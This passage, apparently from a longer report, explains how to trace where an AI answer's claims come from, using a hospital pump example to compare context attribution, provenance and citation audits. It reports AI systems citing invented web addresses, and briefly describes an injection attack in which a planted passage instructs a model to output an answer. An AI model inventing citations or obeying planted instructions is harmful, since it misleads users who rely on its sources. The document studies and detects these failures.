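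It may work poorly on the sentence about alarms, which has no clear named entity. Brink and colleagues say that it struggles with natural text of that kind. It also performed poorly on some unfamiliar subjects. In a conflict test with Mistral, it scored 0.37 on facts about companies, which were almost absent from its training data. Even with a label of "context", the nurse would still have to find out whether the claim came from the manufacturer or the forum.

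To use such a probe, the hospital would need access to the model's hidden states, so in practice it would have to run an open model itself or rely on the provider. Each model also needs its own probe, which may need retraining whenever the model changes. Making one is fairly cheap, at $2.33 in API fees and up to about 10 hours on one graphics processor for the third model.

### Searching the training data

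If a claim came from the model's memory, the nurse might want to see the training text behind it. This is possible only when the developer has published the training data or offers a way to search it. OLMoTrace (2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's open OLMo models. It looks for word sequences in an answer that match the training data exactly, and displays the documents that contain them.

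If the hospital used one of these models, the search might find "can stop an infusion without an alarm" in the manual of another pump. The nurse could then read the passage, see that it describes a different device, and have a good reason not to apply the sentence to the P-40. She could not have found that reason in the pump text or the three inputs.

A match between a model's answer and a training document shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the document influenced the answer. The same phrase may occur in hundreds of documents, and the model might have written it without training on any of them, since common words often appear in the same order. Finding no match also proves little, because the model may have learned the fact from documents that worded it differently.

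Measuring a document's influence directly would mean retraining the model without it and comparing the answers, as in the moon example by Worledge and colleagues. Doing this for every sentence of a large model's output would take far too much computation, so researchers use estimates. Augenstein's group compared methods for finding influential training examples with methods for finding important neurons, and found that they gave different explanations for the same predictions. Training models further on the examples ranked as most influential worked no better than using the same number of random examples. The researchers think this was because the top-ranked examples were too similar to one another, so the test doesn't show that the rankings were wrong. But it does mean that the nurse couldn't tell from a high rank alone which document the model learned about alarms from.

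## Tracing an output by removing inputs

Documents in the context are much easier to test than training documents, because nobody has to retrain the model. The hospital can delete the forum post, run the model again and check whether batch 8 has become less likely to appear in the output. Context attribution, which estimates how much each part of the context influenced an output, mostly relies on such deletions.

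Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced the term and defined the task formally. Software divides the context into units s₁, …, sₙ, which may be documents, paragraphs, sentences or words. The model's original answer R stays fixed. After a deletion, the model doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the software feeds it the old one and reads off how probable each token would have been. For any set S of remaining units, this gives one number:

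f(S) = p(R | S, question)

An attribution method uses these numbers to score each unit. To trace one sentence of the answer, the software uses only that sentence's probability and leaves the earlier sentences in place.

Because the answer is fixed, nobody has to judge whether a new answer makes the same claim as the old one. But f also depends on wording. If, without the notice, the model would have written "run hot" instead of "overheat", then deleting the notice lowers f even though the claim is the same. In the moon example, only a change in the claim counts, so by that standard the notice would have contributed nothing.

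### Leave-one-out

The simplest method deletes one unit at a time. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score as a difference of logarithms:

scoreᵢ = log f(all units) − log f(all units except sᵢ)

Some researchers subtract the plain probabilities instead, which makes small examples easier to follow. Either method requires n + 1 calls to the model for n units, one with the full context and one for each deletion.

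Leave-one-out works well when a claim has a single source. Only the forum post mentions batch 8, so "and 8" should become much less likely without it. The method fails when two sources contain the same fact. Suppose a supplier's bulletin repeats the manufacturer's warning, and the model writes "Batch 7 may overheat." The probabilities here are invented:

| Documents in the context | Probability of the answer |
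|---|---|
| Notice and bulletin | 0.90 |
| Either one alone | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Deleting either document alone lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, so each gets a score of 0.02. Deleting both lowers it by 0.85, so a nurse who saw only the scores would wrongly think that neither document mattered.

The same weakness can hide an attack. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a context in which one passage correctly gives the release date of a television season and another instructs the model to output that date. The model still gives the date when only one of the passages is removed, so the planted instruction gets a low score.

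If the hospital instead gave the model each unit alone, the notice and the bulletin would score 0.88 each. But this approach misses claims that need several sources. In another example from Wang and colleagues, one text states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither text alone makes "Alice is taller than Charlie" likely. The merged claim about batches 7 and 8 also needs two sources, because neither the notice nor the post covers both batches.

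### Random removals and a linear fit

ContextCite deletes many units at once and works out their separate effects afterwards.

1. **Draw random masks.** A mask is a list of zeros and ones that determines which units stay. Each unit has an even chance of staying.
2. **Compute f for each mask.** The software then converts each probability p to the logit scale, log(p / (1 − p)). A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, but a logit can take any value, so a straight line fits it better.
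3. **Fit a linear formula.** The formula is logit f ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, where vᵢ is 1 if unit i stays and 0 if it goes. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.
4. **Read the weights as scores.** The weight wᵢ estimates how much the logit rises when unit i is present.

In most of their tests, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 masks, each requiring one model call. Leave-one-out would take 99 calls for one of their contexts, which had 98 sentences about the weather in Antarctica. Few masks are enough because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sentences. If k of n sentences matter, the number of masks needed grows roughly with k × log n. The same 32 calls can be used to trace every sentence of the answer. The researchers estimate that the method takes 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although the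 calls can run in parallel.

For the notice and the bulletin, a plain linear fit to the four possible masks gives each document a weight of 2.57, so ContextCite would detect both. But the fit is poor: it predicts a probability of 0.69 with one document, and the true value is 0.88. The effects of the two documents aren't additive, because either document adds almost nothing once the other is present.

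Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this problem when many sources repeat the same information. With ten copies of the warning, a random mask has a 1 in 1,024 chance of removing all ten, and a set of 32 masks has about a 3% chance of including one that does. If any copy remains, the probability barely changes, so every copy usually gets a score near zero. The researchers suggest setting aside a few masks and checking whether the fitted formula predicts their results.

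Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the ones that remain. According to the forum post, batch 8 overheats "too", and without the notice a reader can't tell what "too" refers to. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, "he" refers to Charlie, but without the sentence about Charlie, it seems to refer to John.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Applied to a context, it averages what a unit adds over every possible set of other units:

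φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with sᵢ) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain sᵢ. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the units in S come before sᵢ. So the software adds the units to an empty context in every possible order and averages the gain from adding sᵢ.

Two documents can be added in two orders. If the notice is added first, it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.88, a gain of 0.83. If it is added second, the gain is 0.02. Its Shapley value is the average of the two gains, (0.83 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.425, and the bulletin has the same value. Together they add up to 0.85, the difference between having both documents and having neither. If ten copies of the warning produced the same total gain, each would have a value of 0.085.

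The scores split the credit evenly among the copies, but they don't show that one copy would have been enough. A search for the smallest set of sentences that still reproduces the answer would show that.

The exact calculation computes f for every subset of the n units, which takes 2ⁿ calls, or about a million for twenty units. In practice, researchers draw a limited number of random orderings, each of which takes about n calls.

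Wang and colleagues point out that averaging can hide the cases in which a text is useful. In the example about heights, "Alice is taller than Bob" helps mainly when the text about Charlie is already present. They therefore average only the largest gains, for example the top 20%. If the hospital kept only the larger of each document's two gains, the notice and the bulletin would score 0.83 each. Both would be easy to find, but their scores would add up to 1.66, so they would no longer be shares of the credit.

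### Reducing the cost

AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out in three ways:

- **Reusing work.** Two contexts that begin with the same text share the calculations for that part. Storing these should halve the work, and made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast in practice.
- **Deleting groups first.** The software deletes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the highest scores, and then tests only their sentences. For one 70-billion-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, paragraph scores correlated at 0.97 with the sum of their sentences' scores.
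- **Using a smaller model.** A smaller model from the same family scores the large model's answer. The correlation with the large model's scores was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion weights and 0.88 for one with 1 billion.

Combining these methods made the calculation up to 300 times as fast. Liu and colleagues tested them on answering questions from documents, where usually only a few passages matter. The smaller model's results could mislead the hospital if the large model has learned a fact that the smaller one hasn't, because the smaller model's answer would then depend more on the document.

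TracLLM searches for the K most influential texts in the context. It divides the context into 2K groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups and splits those in half, repeating until each remaining group contains one text. The score can come from leave-one-out, Shapley values or another method. The choice of method still matters because if two copies of a fact fall into different groups, leave-one-out may give both groups low scores and the search may discard them.

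*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids rerunning the model on reduced contexts. Its software stores the model's hidden state before each token of the context, together with that token. For each token of the answer, it finds the stored states closest to the model's hidden state at that point and counts each one as a vote for the token stored with it. It then computes exact Shapley values for this vote, which doesn't require going through every subset.

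TokenShapley can trace a single number or name inside a sentence, and Xiao and colleagues report 11–23% better accuracy than earlier methods on that task. But a context token can raise the vote for an answer token only if the two are identical. If the notice has "overheat" and the model writes "get too hot", "overheat" can't raise the vote for "hot". The method is therefore better suited to copied details than to paraphrases.

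For a context of 200 sentences, the number of calls looks like this:

| Method | Model calls for n units | For 200 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 201 |
| ContextCite | 32 in most tests | 32 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | About 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| Shapley values from 20 random orderings | About 20n | About 4,000 |
| AttriBoT, with 20 paragraphs of ten sentences, two of them kept | One per paragraph, then one per remaining sentence, plus two | 42 |
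| TracLLM with leave-one-out, K = 5 | About 2K per round | About 60 |
| TokenShapley | No reruns on reduced contexts | None |

All these methods need either the probability the model assigns to a fixed text or its hidden states. If a provider doesn't reveal these, the hospital could score the answer with an open model, but it would then be measuring how its documents influence the open model rather than the one that wrote the answer.

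### How researchers test the scores

Researchers usually have no independent record of what influenced an answer, so they test the scores with further deletions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures. The first is the drop in log-probability after deleting the k highest-scoring units. A larger drop means the method found units with more influence. With the notice and the bulletin, the drop is only 0.02 for k = 1, whichever document a method ranks first, but 2.89 for k = 2.

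The second measure, the linear datamodeling score, uses random deletions. For each deletion, the software adds up the scores of the remaining units. It then compares how these sums rank the deletions with how the actual probabilities rank them. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical.

Both measures favour methods that work by deletion. Leave-one-out is the best possible method at k = 1, because it measures the same drop as the test. ContextCite fits its weights to random deletions, and the datamodeling score tests predictions about random deletions. When Trinh and colleagues attributed Llama-3-8B's answers to questions about Wikipedia articles, ContextCite had a datamodeling score of 0.97, compared with 0.39 for TokenShapley. Some of that gap may arise because ContextCite matches the test more closely.

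The datamodeling score also ignores the size of an effect. Leave-one-out gives the notice and the bulletin 0.02 each, and the Shapley method gives them 0.425 each. Both sets of scores correctly predict that the answer is least likely with neither document and most likely with both, so both get a perfect 1.

### When the model already knows the fact

Removing inputs works best when a source makes the model write something it otherwise wouldn't, as attacks often do. ContextCite ranked a planted instruction as the most influential sentence in more than 95% of cases, and TracLLM found 89% of the false passages that one attack had planted in a question-answering set.

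The manufacturer's notice gets a low score if the model already learned its warning in training. Suppose the model writes "Batch 7 may overheat" with a probability of 0.90 when given the notice and 0.86 when given no documents. The notice then scores only 0.04. Shapley values give the same score when there is only one document. They handled the duplicate bulletin well only because the calculation included a case with both documents removed. Here, the second copy of the fact is in the model's weights, so deleting text from the context doesn't remove it.

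Trinh and colleagues tested this by planting knowledge in models. They fine-tuned (further trained) three open models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on one of two collections of cybersecurity texts. They used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed by training only a small set of added weights. When the models were given no documents, fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

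For each of 1,987 questions, the researchers selected three passages from the collection used for training and three from the other. GPT-4o joined the six passages into one readable document while keeping track of where each began. The researchers ran ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on the models before and after fine-tuning.

Their first measure used correct answers instead of probabilities. They checked how much of the accuracy gained from the six passages remained when the model had only the top-ranked ones, and how much disappeared when those were removed. TracLLM did best in seven of nine comparisons. With Qwen3-32B, the three passages TracLLM ranked highest preserved the entire gain on their own, but deleting them removed only 44% of it, so the other three must have contained much of the same information.

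The second measure compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, giving most weight to the top of the list. Identical rankings score 1, and two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average. The results ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, so the lowest were close to chance.

Trinh and colleagues argue that a reliable method should give a passage the same importance whether or not the model already knows its content. That is reasonable for finding which passages support the answer, but less so for measuring influence, because a passage really does have less influence when the model already knows the fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call such low scores unintuitive behaviour, not an error. But the nurse can't tell from a score of 0.04 whether the notice is irrelevant or repeats what the model knows. A system that stopped treating an output as untrusted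 because a suspicious input scored low could go wrong for the same reason.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the scores could separate passages the model had trained on from passages that were new to it. The four methods don't label passages this way, so the researchers added rules to convert the scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, a passage with an above-average share of the total score counted as new. The best result, from TokenShapley with Llama-3-8B, was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

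This last test was hard because it used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any document, so deleting a new passage might change the answer as little as deleting a familiar one. The labels record which passages the model had trained on, but don't establish which ones it used for a particular answer. Still, the near-chance result shows that a low score is poor evidence that a passage was in the training data.

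The experiment has other limits. Knowledge from a short round of LoRA fine-tuning may behave differently from knowledge a model learned in its original training. Trinh and colleagues recommend testing other forms of fine-tuning. All the questions were multiple-choice and about cybersecurity, so the figures may not apply to a free-form summary of hospital documents.

### Long answers

Long answers are also harder to trace because the model uses its own earlier sentences as it writes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year comes from a document. But when ContextCite traces the second sentence, it leaves the first in place, and the model can work out the age from it. Deleting the document may therefore have no effect on the second sentence, in which case ContextCite would find no source for the age.

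Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace such indirect influence with a method called CAGE. They first use an existing attribution method to score the direct influence of every earlier piece of text, including the model's own sentences, on each new sentence. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. The result is a graph in which arrows run from earlier text to later text. The total influence T of input p on sentence i is its direct influence A plus everything that arrives through earlier sentences j:

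T(i, p) = A(i, p) + Σⱼ A(i, j) × T(j, p)

Suppose the assistant writes "Batches 7 and 8 overheat. Keep both out of warm rooms." The first sentence gets 0.6 of its influence from the notice and 0.4 from the forum post. The second gets 0.2 directly from the notice and 0.8 from the first sentence. The notice's total influence on the second sentence is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, and the forum post's is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A method that counts only direct influence would miss the forum post's influence on the second sentence, although the advice about batch 8 depends on that post.

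Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, using four small models and five underlying attribution methods. They measured how many relevant sentences received a fair share of the attribution. CAGE did better than direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. However, the irrelevant sentences were easy to recognise because each one read "Unrelated sentence."

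Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as a simplified model of influence, not a picture of the language model's internal computation. Two of its assumptions matter for the hospital. CAGE sets negative scores to zero, so it ignores inputs that make a statement less likely, such as "cause not confirmed" in the notice. It also makes the influences on each sentence add up to 1 without counting what the model learned in training. CAGE would therefore divide all the influence on the sentence about alarms among the prompt's contents, even if the claim came from the model's weights.

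ContextCite and CAGE can give different scores for the same sentence because they measure different things. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that an attribution score has no clear meaning until someone specifies five things: which number the method explains, what stays fixed, which part of the output is examined, how the model generates text, and which pieces of text can receive a score.

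Nguyen illustrates this with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, "Le chien est" ranks high for "noir", because those words help predict what comes next. If only the English sentence can receive a score, "black" ranks highest. Both results are correct. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from high scores on the model's own words that the prompt didn't matter.

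He measured the effect on 120 short questions with a small open model and Integrated Gradients, a method that tracks how the model's output changes as its input goes from blank to the real text. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting markers. When he allowed only the prompt to receive scores, on average nearly half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.

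Even using the logarithm of a token's probability instead of the probability itself changed the ranking, and the correlation between the two was only 0.47. The answers had at most 16 tokens and Nguyen tested only one attribution method, so the percentages may differ for long summaries. If the hospital stores attribution scores with the pump text, it should also store these five choices. Otherwise, a later reader could mistake a change of settings for a change in the sources' influence.

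## Finding the sentences that reproduce or match an output

A nurse checking the claim that batches 7 and 8 overheat would find a few sentences from the input easier to use than attribution scores. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) looks for such sentences by rerunning the model on part of its input. If the model gives an equivalent answer to the same question, the paper calls that part verifiable provenance.

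Model L gives the answer A = L(T, Q) to question Q about text T. A selection P of sentences from T, kept in their original order, is verifiable provenance if L(P, Q) is equivalent to A. For the question "Which P-40 batches overheat?", the model should answer "7 and 8" from the notice and the forum post together, but not from either alone. The hospital log isn't needed.

ContextCite measures how probable the original answer remains after a deletion. Lin and colleagues instead have the model write a new answer and check whether it is equivalent to the original, so a change from "overheat" to "run hot" doesn't matter. They accept identical answers and use a language model to judge the rest. On 2,000 test pairs, the five models they tried as judges were right about 94% of the time.

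### Minimal selections

The full text always reproduces the answer, so the researchers look for a smaller selection of sentences that also reproduces it. A selection is minimal if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer, and strictly minimal if no smaller part of it reproduces the answer.

Deleting one sentence at a time can miss the smallest selection that reproduces an output. In an example from the paper, a text has four sentences, and only three selections reproduce the answer: sentence 1, sentences 1 to 3, and the full text. The search deletes sentence 4 and then stops, because no pair of sentences reproduces the answer, so it never tests sentence 1 alone.

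This can't happen if the task is strongly monotonic, which means that adding more of the text to a successful selection never changes the answer. Lin and colleagues tested this with three models and three sets of questions. For each question, they took a minimal selection and tried 100 random larger selections that contained it. Between 81% and 98% of the larger selections reproduced the answer, depending on the model and the set of questions. These are percentages of selections, so we can't tell from them how many questions met the condition in full.

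A weaker condition requires only one path from each successful selection to the full text, adding one sentence at a time without changing the answer. The researchers found such a path from their minimal selection in 96% to 100% of cases. They state that under this condition every minimal selection is strictly minimal, but their proof assumes that the path passes through the selection where the search stopped, which isn't always true. Suppose {1}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and the full four-sentence text all reproduce the answer. A path leads from {1} through {1, 4} and {1, 2, 4} to the full text, but a search that deletes sentence 4 first still gets stuck at {1, 2, 3}. This is a small fault for the nurse, who would only have a few extra sentences to read.

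### The search and its cost

For scientific papers averaging 9,000 tokens, deleting one sentence at a time took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question. The BLIP system has two phases.

1. **Prune.** The software divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It adds blocks from the top of the list until the model reproduces the answer. If about eight blocks aren't enough, it switches to a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible cut-off points in the list.
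2. **Refine.** The software deletes sentences from the end of what remains and restores them if the answer changes. After each success it doubles the number it deletes at once, and after a failure it goes back to one. It repeats this until it can't remove any single sentence.

The recommended version cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the original question and took about 4 to 10 seconds, not counting the preparation for the ranking. The selections averaged between 3% and 11% of the text.

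Lin and colleagues compared this with two methods that need less computation, using five sets of 500 questions. One was to ask a model which sentences contributed to its answer. The other was retrieval by embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The table shows how often the chosen sentences reproduced the answer.

| Who or what chose the sentences | Average | Range across the five sets |
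|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 59–71% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 65–79% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 53% | 37–68% |
| Retrieval of 10% of the text | 63% | 49–78% |

These are older models, and newer ones may choose better. BLIP scored 100% because it returns only selections that have already passed this test. A selection that fails the test can still be enough for a person. In a small user study, readers understood that "we employed 29,239 people" referred to Amazon, while the model needed another sentence with the company's name.

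Better evidence comes from 200 questions about tables, for which the researchers knew which rows contained the answer. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of the questions, depending on the table and the difficulty, compared with 62% to 79% for GPT-4o.

### Sufficient sentences and used sentences

BLIP shows that the model can produce the answer from the selected sentences, but not that it used them when it had the full text. If the supplier's bulletin repeats the manufacturer's warning, the model can produce the answer from the bulletin and the forum post just as well as from the notice and the post. BLIP returns only one of these pairs, so the nurse doesn't learn about the other. An optional search for up to five selections raises the computation to about 1.8 times that of the original question, and it may still miss some.

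Some selections reproduce the answer by coincidence. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about a paper's year of publication, where an unrelated entry in the reference list contains the same year. Another example is the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which the model can reproduce from the number 3 alone. The researchers say their method is not suited to averages, and they rely on a person to reject coincidences like the matching year in the reference list.

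In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed looking for the smallest part of an input that is enough for a model to make the same decision. They applied this to models that classify text, images and genetic data. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that what remains can be meaningless to a reader. They removed words from the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" until only "did" remained. The model, which still had the accompanying paragraph, gave the same correct answer with more confidence. Selecting whole sentences instead of single words makes nonsense less likely, but the selected sentences can still be irrelevant.

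If the model learned the answer in training, it may give the same answer without any sentences, in which case the empty selection qualifies. Lin and colleagues don't discuss this case, although it could affect HotpotQA, one of their question sets. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o answered 41% of the HotpotQA questions they tested exactly right without the documents. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a model told to use its own knowledge got 67% right. The instructions matter because a model told to answer only from the documents may refuse when it has none.

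The hospital could check for this by asking the question once without any documents. The problem is harder to notice when the model knows only half the answer. If it learned the manufacturer's warning about batch 7 in training, it might still answer "7 and 8" when given only the forum post, "batch 8 overheats too". BLIP would then delete the manufacturer's notice, and the nurse would see only an anonymous post as the basis for a warning that the manufacturer had signed.

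### Repeated runs and long summaries

The test assumes that the model gives the same answer to the same prompt. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, and ran each question 50 times. The most common answer accounted for 93% to 99% of runs when they compared exact words, and 97% to 99.8% when a model judged whether answers were equivalent. They also treated answers as tied if their probabilities were within 0.01 of each other, which is possible only if the provider reveals probabilities.

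The remaining variation comes from rounding. Servers process several requests together, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the make-up of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This can change the rounded result slightly, which can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores. In a demonstration from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B departed from its usual answer at token 58 when the server processed eight copies of the prompt together, but not when it processed 32 or 128. Such a change is more likely in a long summary than in a short answer, and every token after it may differ too.

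Lin and colleagues suggest that their method covers requests such as "summarize all medical aspects in the document", but they tested it only on questions. A summary uses much of its source, so even a minimal selection would be long and take a lot of computation to find. The judge would also have to compare many claims, and a change in any one could make it count the summaries as different. The hospital could turn each sentence of the summary into a question and run BLIP on that. But that would trace the answer to a new prompt, and the model may have used the inputs differently when it wrote the summary.

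### Matching from outside the model

BLIP needs the same model that wrote the answer, which the provider may have retired. Matching uses only the texts, searching everything the model received for the passage most similar to each output sentence.

In *LMLineage*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this kind from Lenovo's security lab. The system runs alongside an agent, records the agent's inputs and outputs, and makes no extra calls to its model.

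1. In each input document, the software finds the stretch of words that best matches the output sentence word by word.
2. It computes embeddings for the sentence and for each of these stretches, and compares them.
3. It links the sentence to the document with the most similar stretch.
4. It reports the similarity as its confidence and credits the remainder to the model's own knowledge.

In one example, the software attributes 72% of a sentence to the user's message and 28% to the model. The 28% doesn't measure what the model remembered, because the software credits any shortfall from 100% similarity to the model's knowledge, even when the sentence is a faithful paraphrase of the message in different words.

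Hou and colleagues tested the system on answers to ten questions in Chinese, each with three web pages. A language model proposed the correct source for each of 71 sentences written by one model, and a person reviewed its suggestions. There was no independent annotator. They then had three other models answer the same questions and scored the results against the labels for the first model's sentences. Those labels may not fit the other models' sentences.

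The software chose the correct type of source (the user's message, the web or the model itself) for 66% to 79% of sentences. When the researchers joined the cases into longer sessions, accuracy fell to between 55% and 63%. They didn't measure whether the software had found the right passage.

They also don't report accuracy on paraphrases separately. They do show that comparing spelling is useless for most of these sentences, with an average similarity of about 0.05. Embeddings work better, but they may not be sensitive enough to changes in wording. When the researchers replaced 75% of the words in a text at random, its embedding similarity to the original fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. The score is therefore unlikely to change much when "may overheat" becomes "overheats" or batch 7 becomes batch 8.

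Hou and colleagues have applied for a patent on the method, so they have a commercial interest in these results. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested matching on a larger scale, also with models that are now old. Eight graduate students checked the sources of about 5,200 sentences from existing summaries and answers, after GPT-4o had proposed labels. Three matching methods combined found about three quarters of the correct source sentences, but only a third of the sentences they returned were correct. When Gemini 1.5 Pro chose among the candidates, precision rose to 74%, but the share of correct sources found fell to between 55% and 59%. In a separate test of GPT-4o, quotations were the easiest relationship to recognise and inferences the hardest.

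*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained on a language model's prompts and responses. The network estimates which prompt sentences influenced an output sentence without calling the language model again, but it must be trained separately for each model.

### "Batches 7 and 8 overheat"

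For this sentence, removal, reproduction and matching can each point to different inputs, especially if the model already knew about batch 7.

| Method | What it tests | If the model never learned the warning | If it learned the warning in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Whether the sentence becomes less likely without an input | The notice and the post both score high | The post scores high, but the notice may score low |
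| Reproduction | Which inputs are enough to get the claim again | The notice and the post together | Possibly the post alone |
| Matching | Which input is most similar to the sentence | The notice or the post, whichever is closer in wording | The same as before |

Matching works especially poorly on merged claims, because LMLineage links each sentence to one main document and this sentence draws on two. It might pick neither. If the nurse had asked "Do batches 7 and 8 overheat?", her own question would be the closest match. Hou and colleagues saw this problem in 7 of 10 test sessions, where the user's question repeatedly scored higher than the web page that the software should have found.

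Even if a method finds both the notice and the post, the nurse still has to compare them with the claim. The notice contains the word "may", which the model left out. If BLIP reruns the model on the same two inputs, the model will probably leave out "may" again, and BLIP will count the claim as reproduced. If "cause not confirmed" were a separate sentence in the notice, BLIP would delete it, because the model can name both batches without it.

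## How accurate the citations in AI answers are

Most people who want to check an AI answer will click on a citation, if there is one, rather than rerun the model on parts of its input. The hospital's assistant could print a source after each sentence of the pump text, so that the nurse could quickly open the manufacturer's notice. What she can conclude from that link depends partly on how the system attached it.

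### Four ways to attach a citation

When the model writes citations as part of its answer, it generates web addresses token by token, like any other text, so it can produce a plausible address for a page that never existed. A developer can prevent this by numbering the documents in the context and letting the model write only a number, which software turns into a link. The link then leads to a real document, but the model can still pick the wrong number. If it writes "Batch 8 overheats [1]" and document 1 is the manufacturer's notice, the nurse will open a signed notice that doesn't mention batch 8.

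A system can also search for sources after the model writes its answer. *RARR*, by Luyu Gao and colleagues (2023), is an early example. A search returns pages that exist, and the system can check whether each one supports the sentence before adding the link. But as with a search of the training data, a match doesn't show where the model got the claim.

In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), Slobodkin and colleagues reversed the order, so that the model first chooses passages from its documents and then writes the sentence from them. This guarantees the passages were available when the model wrote the sentence, and it gives the nurse only a few lines to read. The model can still drop the "may" from a passage or add something it learned in training.

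A provider's interface can return a pointer to exact characters in a document that the developer supplied. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's Citations API as an example. With such a pointer, the hospital's software could copy "may overheat above 35 °C" from the notice and display it beside the model's sentence. If the hospital had also verified the signature on the notice, the nurse would know that these were the manufacturer's words. She would still have to decide whether they support the sentence, because a pointer only locates text.

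None of these methods guarantees that a citation supports its claim unless something checks that it does. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saxena and colleagues that compared inline citations with ones added afterwards and found a trade-off between coverage and correctness.

### Precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the sentence they are attached to. Most audits call it citation accuracy. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited sources support, leaving out sentences that don't need a source. Suppose the assistant writes three sentences about the pumps, with four citations:

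| Sentence | Cited sources | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| "Batch 7 of the P-40 may overheat above 35 °C." | Notice, hospital log | Notice |
| "A forum user reports that batch 8 overheats too." | Notice, forum post | Forum post |
| "Overheating can stop an infusion without an alarm." | None | None |

Two of the four citations are correct, so precision is 50%. Two of the three sentences have a cited source that supports them, so recall is 67%.

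It is easy to raise precision or recall in a way that lowers the other. If the assistant cited all three inputs for every sentence, recall would stay at 67% but precision would fall to 2/9, or 22%. If it cited only the notice for the first sentence and nothing for the others, precision would be 100% and recall 33%. An audit that reports only precision therefore favours systems that cite rarely.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, add a measure called citation thoroughness. They make two tables with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In table C, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In table F, it is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it. Then:

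accuracy = Σ (C × F) / Σ C

thoroughness = Σ (C × F) / Σ F

In the pump example, only two cells of F are 1, and the answer cites both sources correctly. Thoroughness is therefore 100%, even though nothing supports the sentence about alarms. An auditor would have to measure recall or count unsupported statements separately to catch that sentence.

### Addresses that do not exist

A broken link is the easiest citation failure to detect. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited in answers to research questions. Some of the systems were models with a search tool, and others were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations.

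Software requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The researchers counted a dead address as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it did not. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses were dead, and between 3% and 13% were counted as invented.

| System | Addresses checked | Dead | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
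| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Stale and invented addresses have different causes. About two thirds of OpenAI Deep Research's dead links once led to real pages, so the agent probably found them in an outdated search index. Every dead link from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was apparently invented, which suggests these models wrote some addresses without taking them from search results. Rao and colleagues couldn't confirm either explanation, because the providers don't reveal how their systems retrieve pages.

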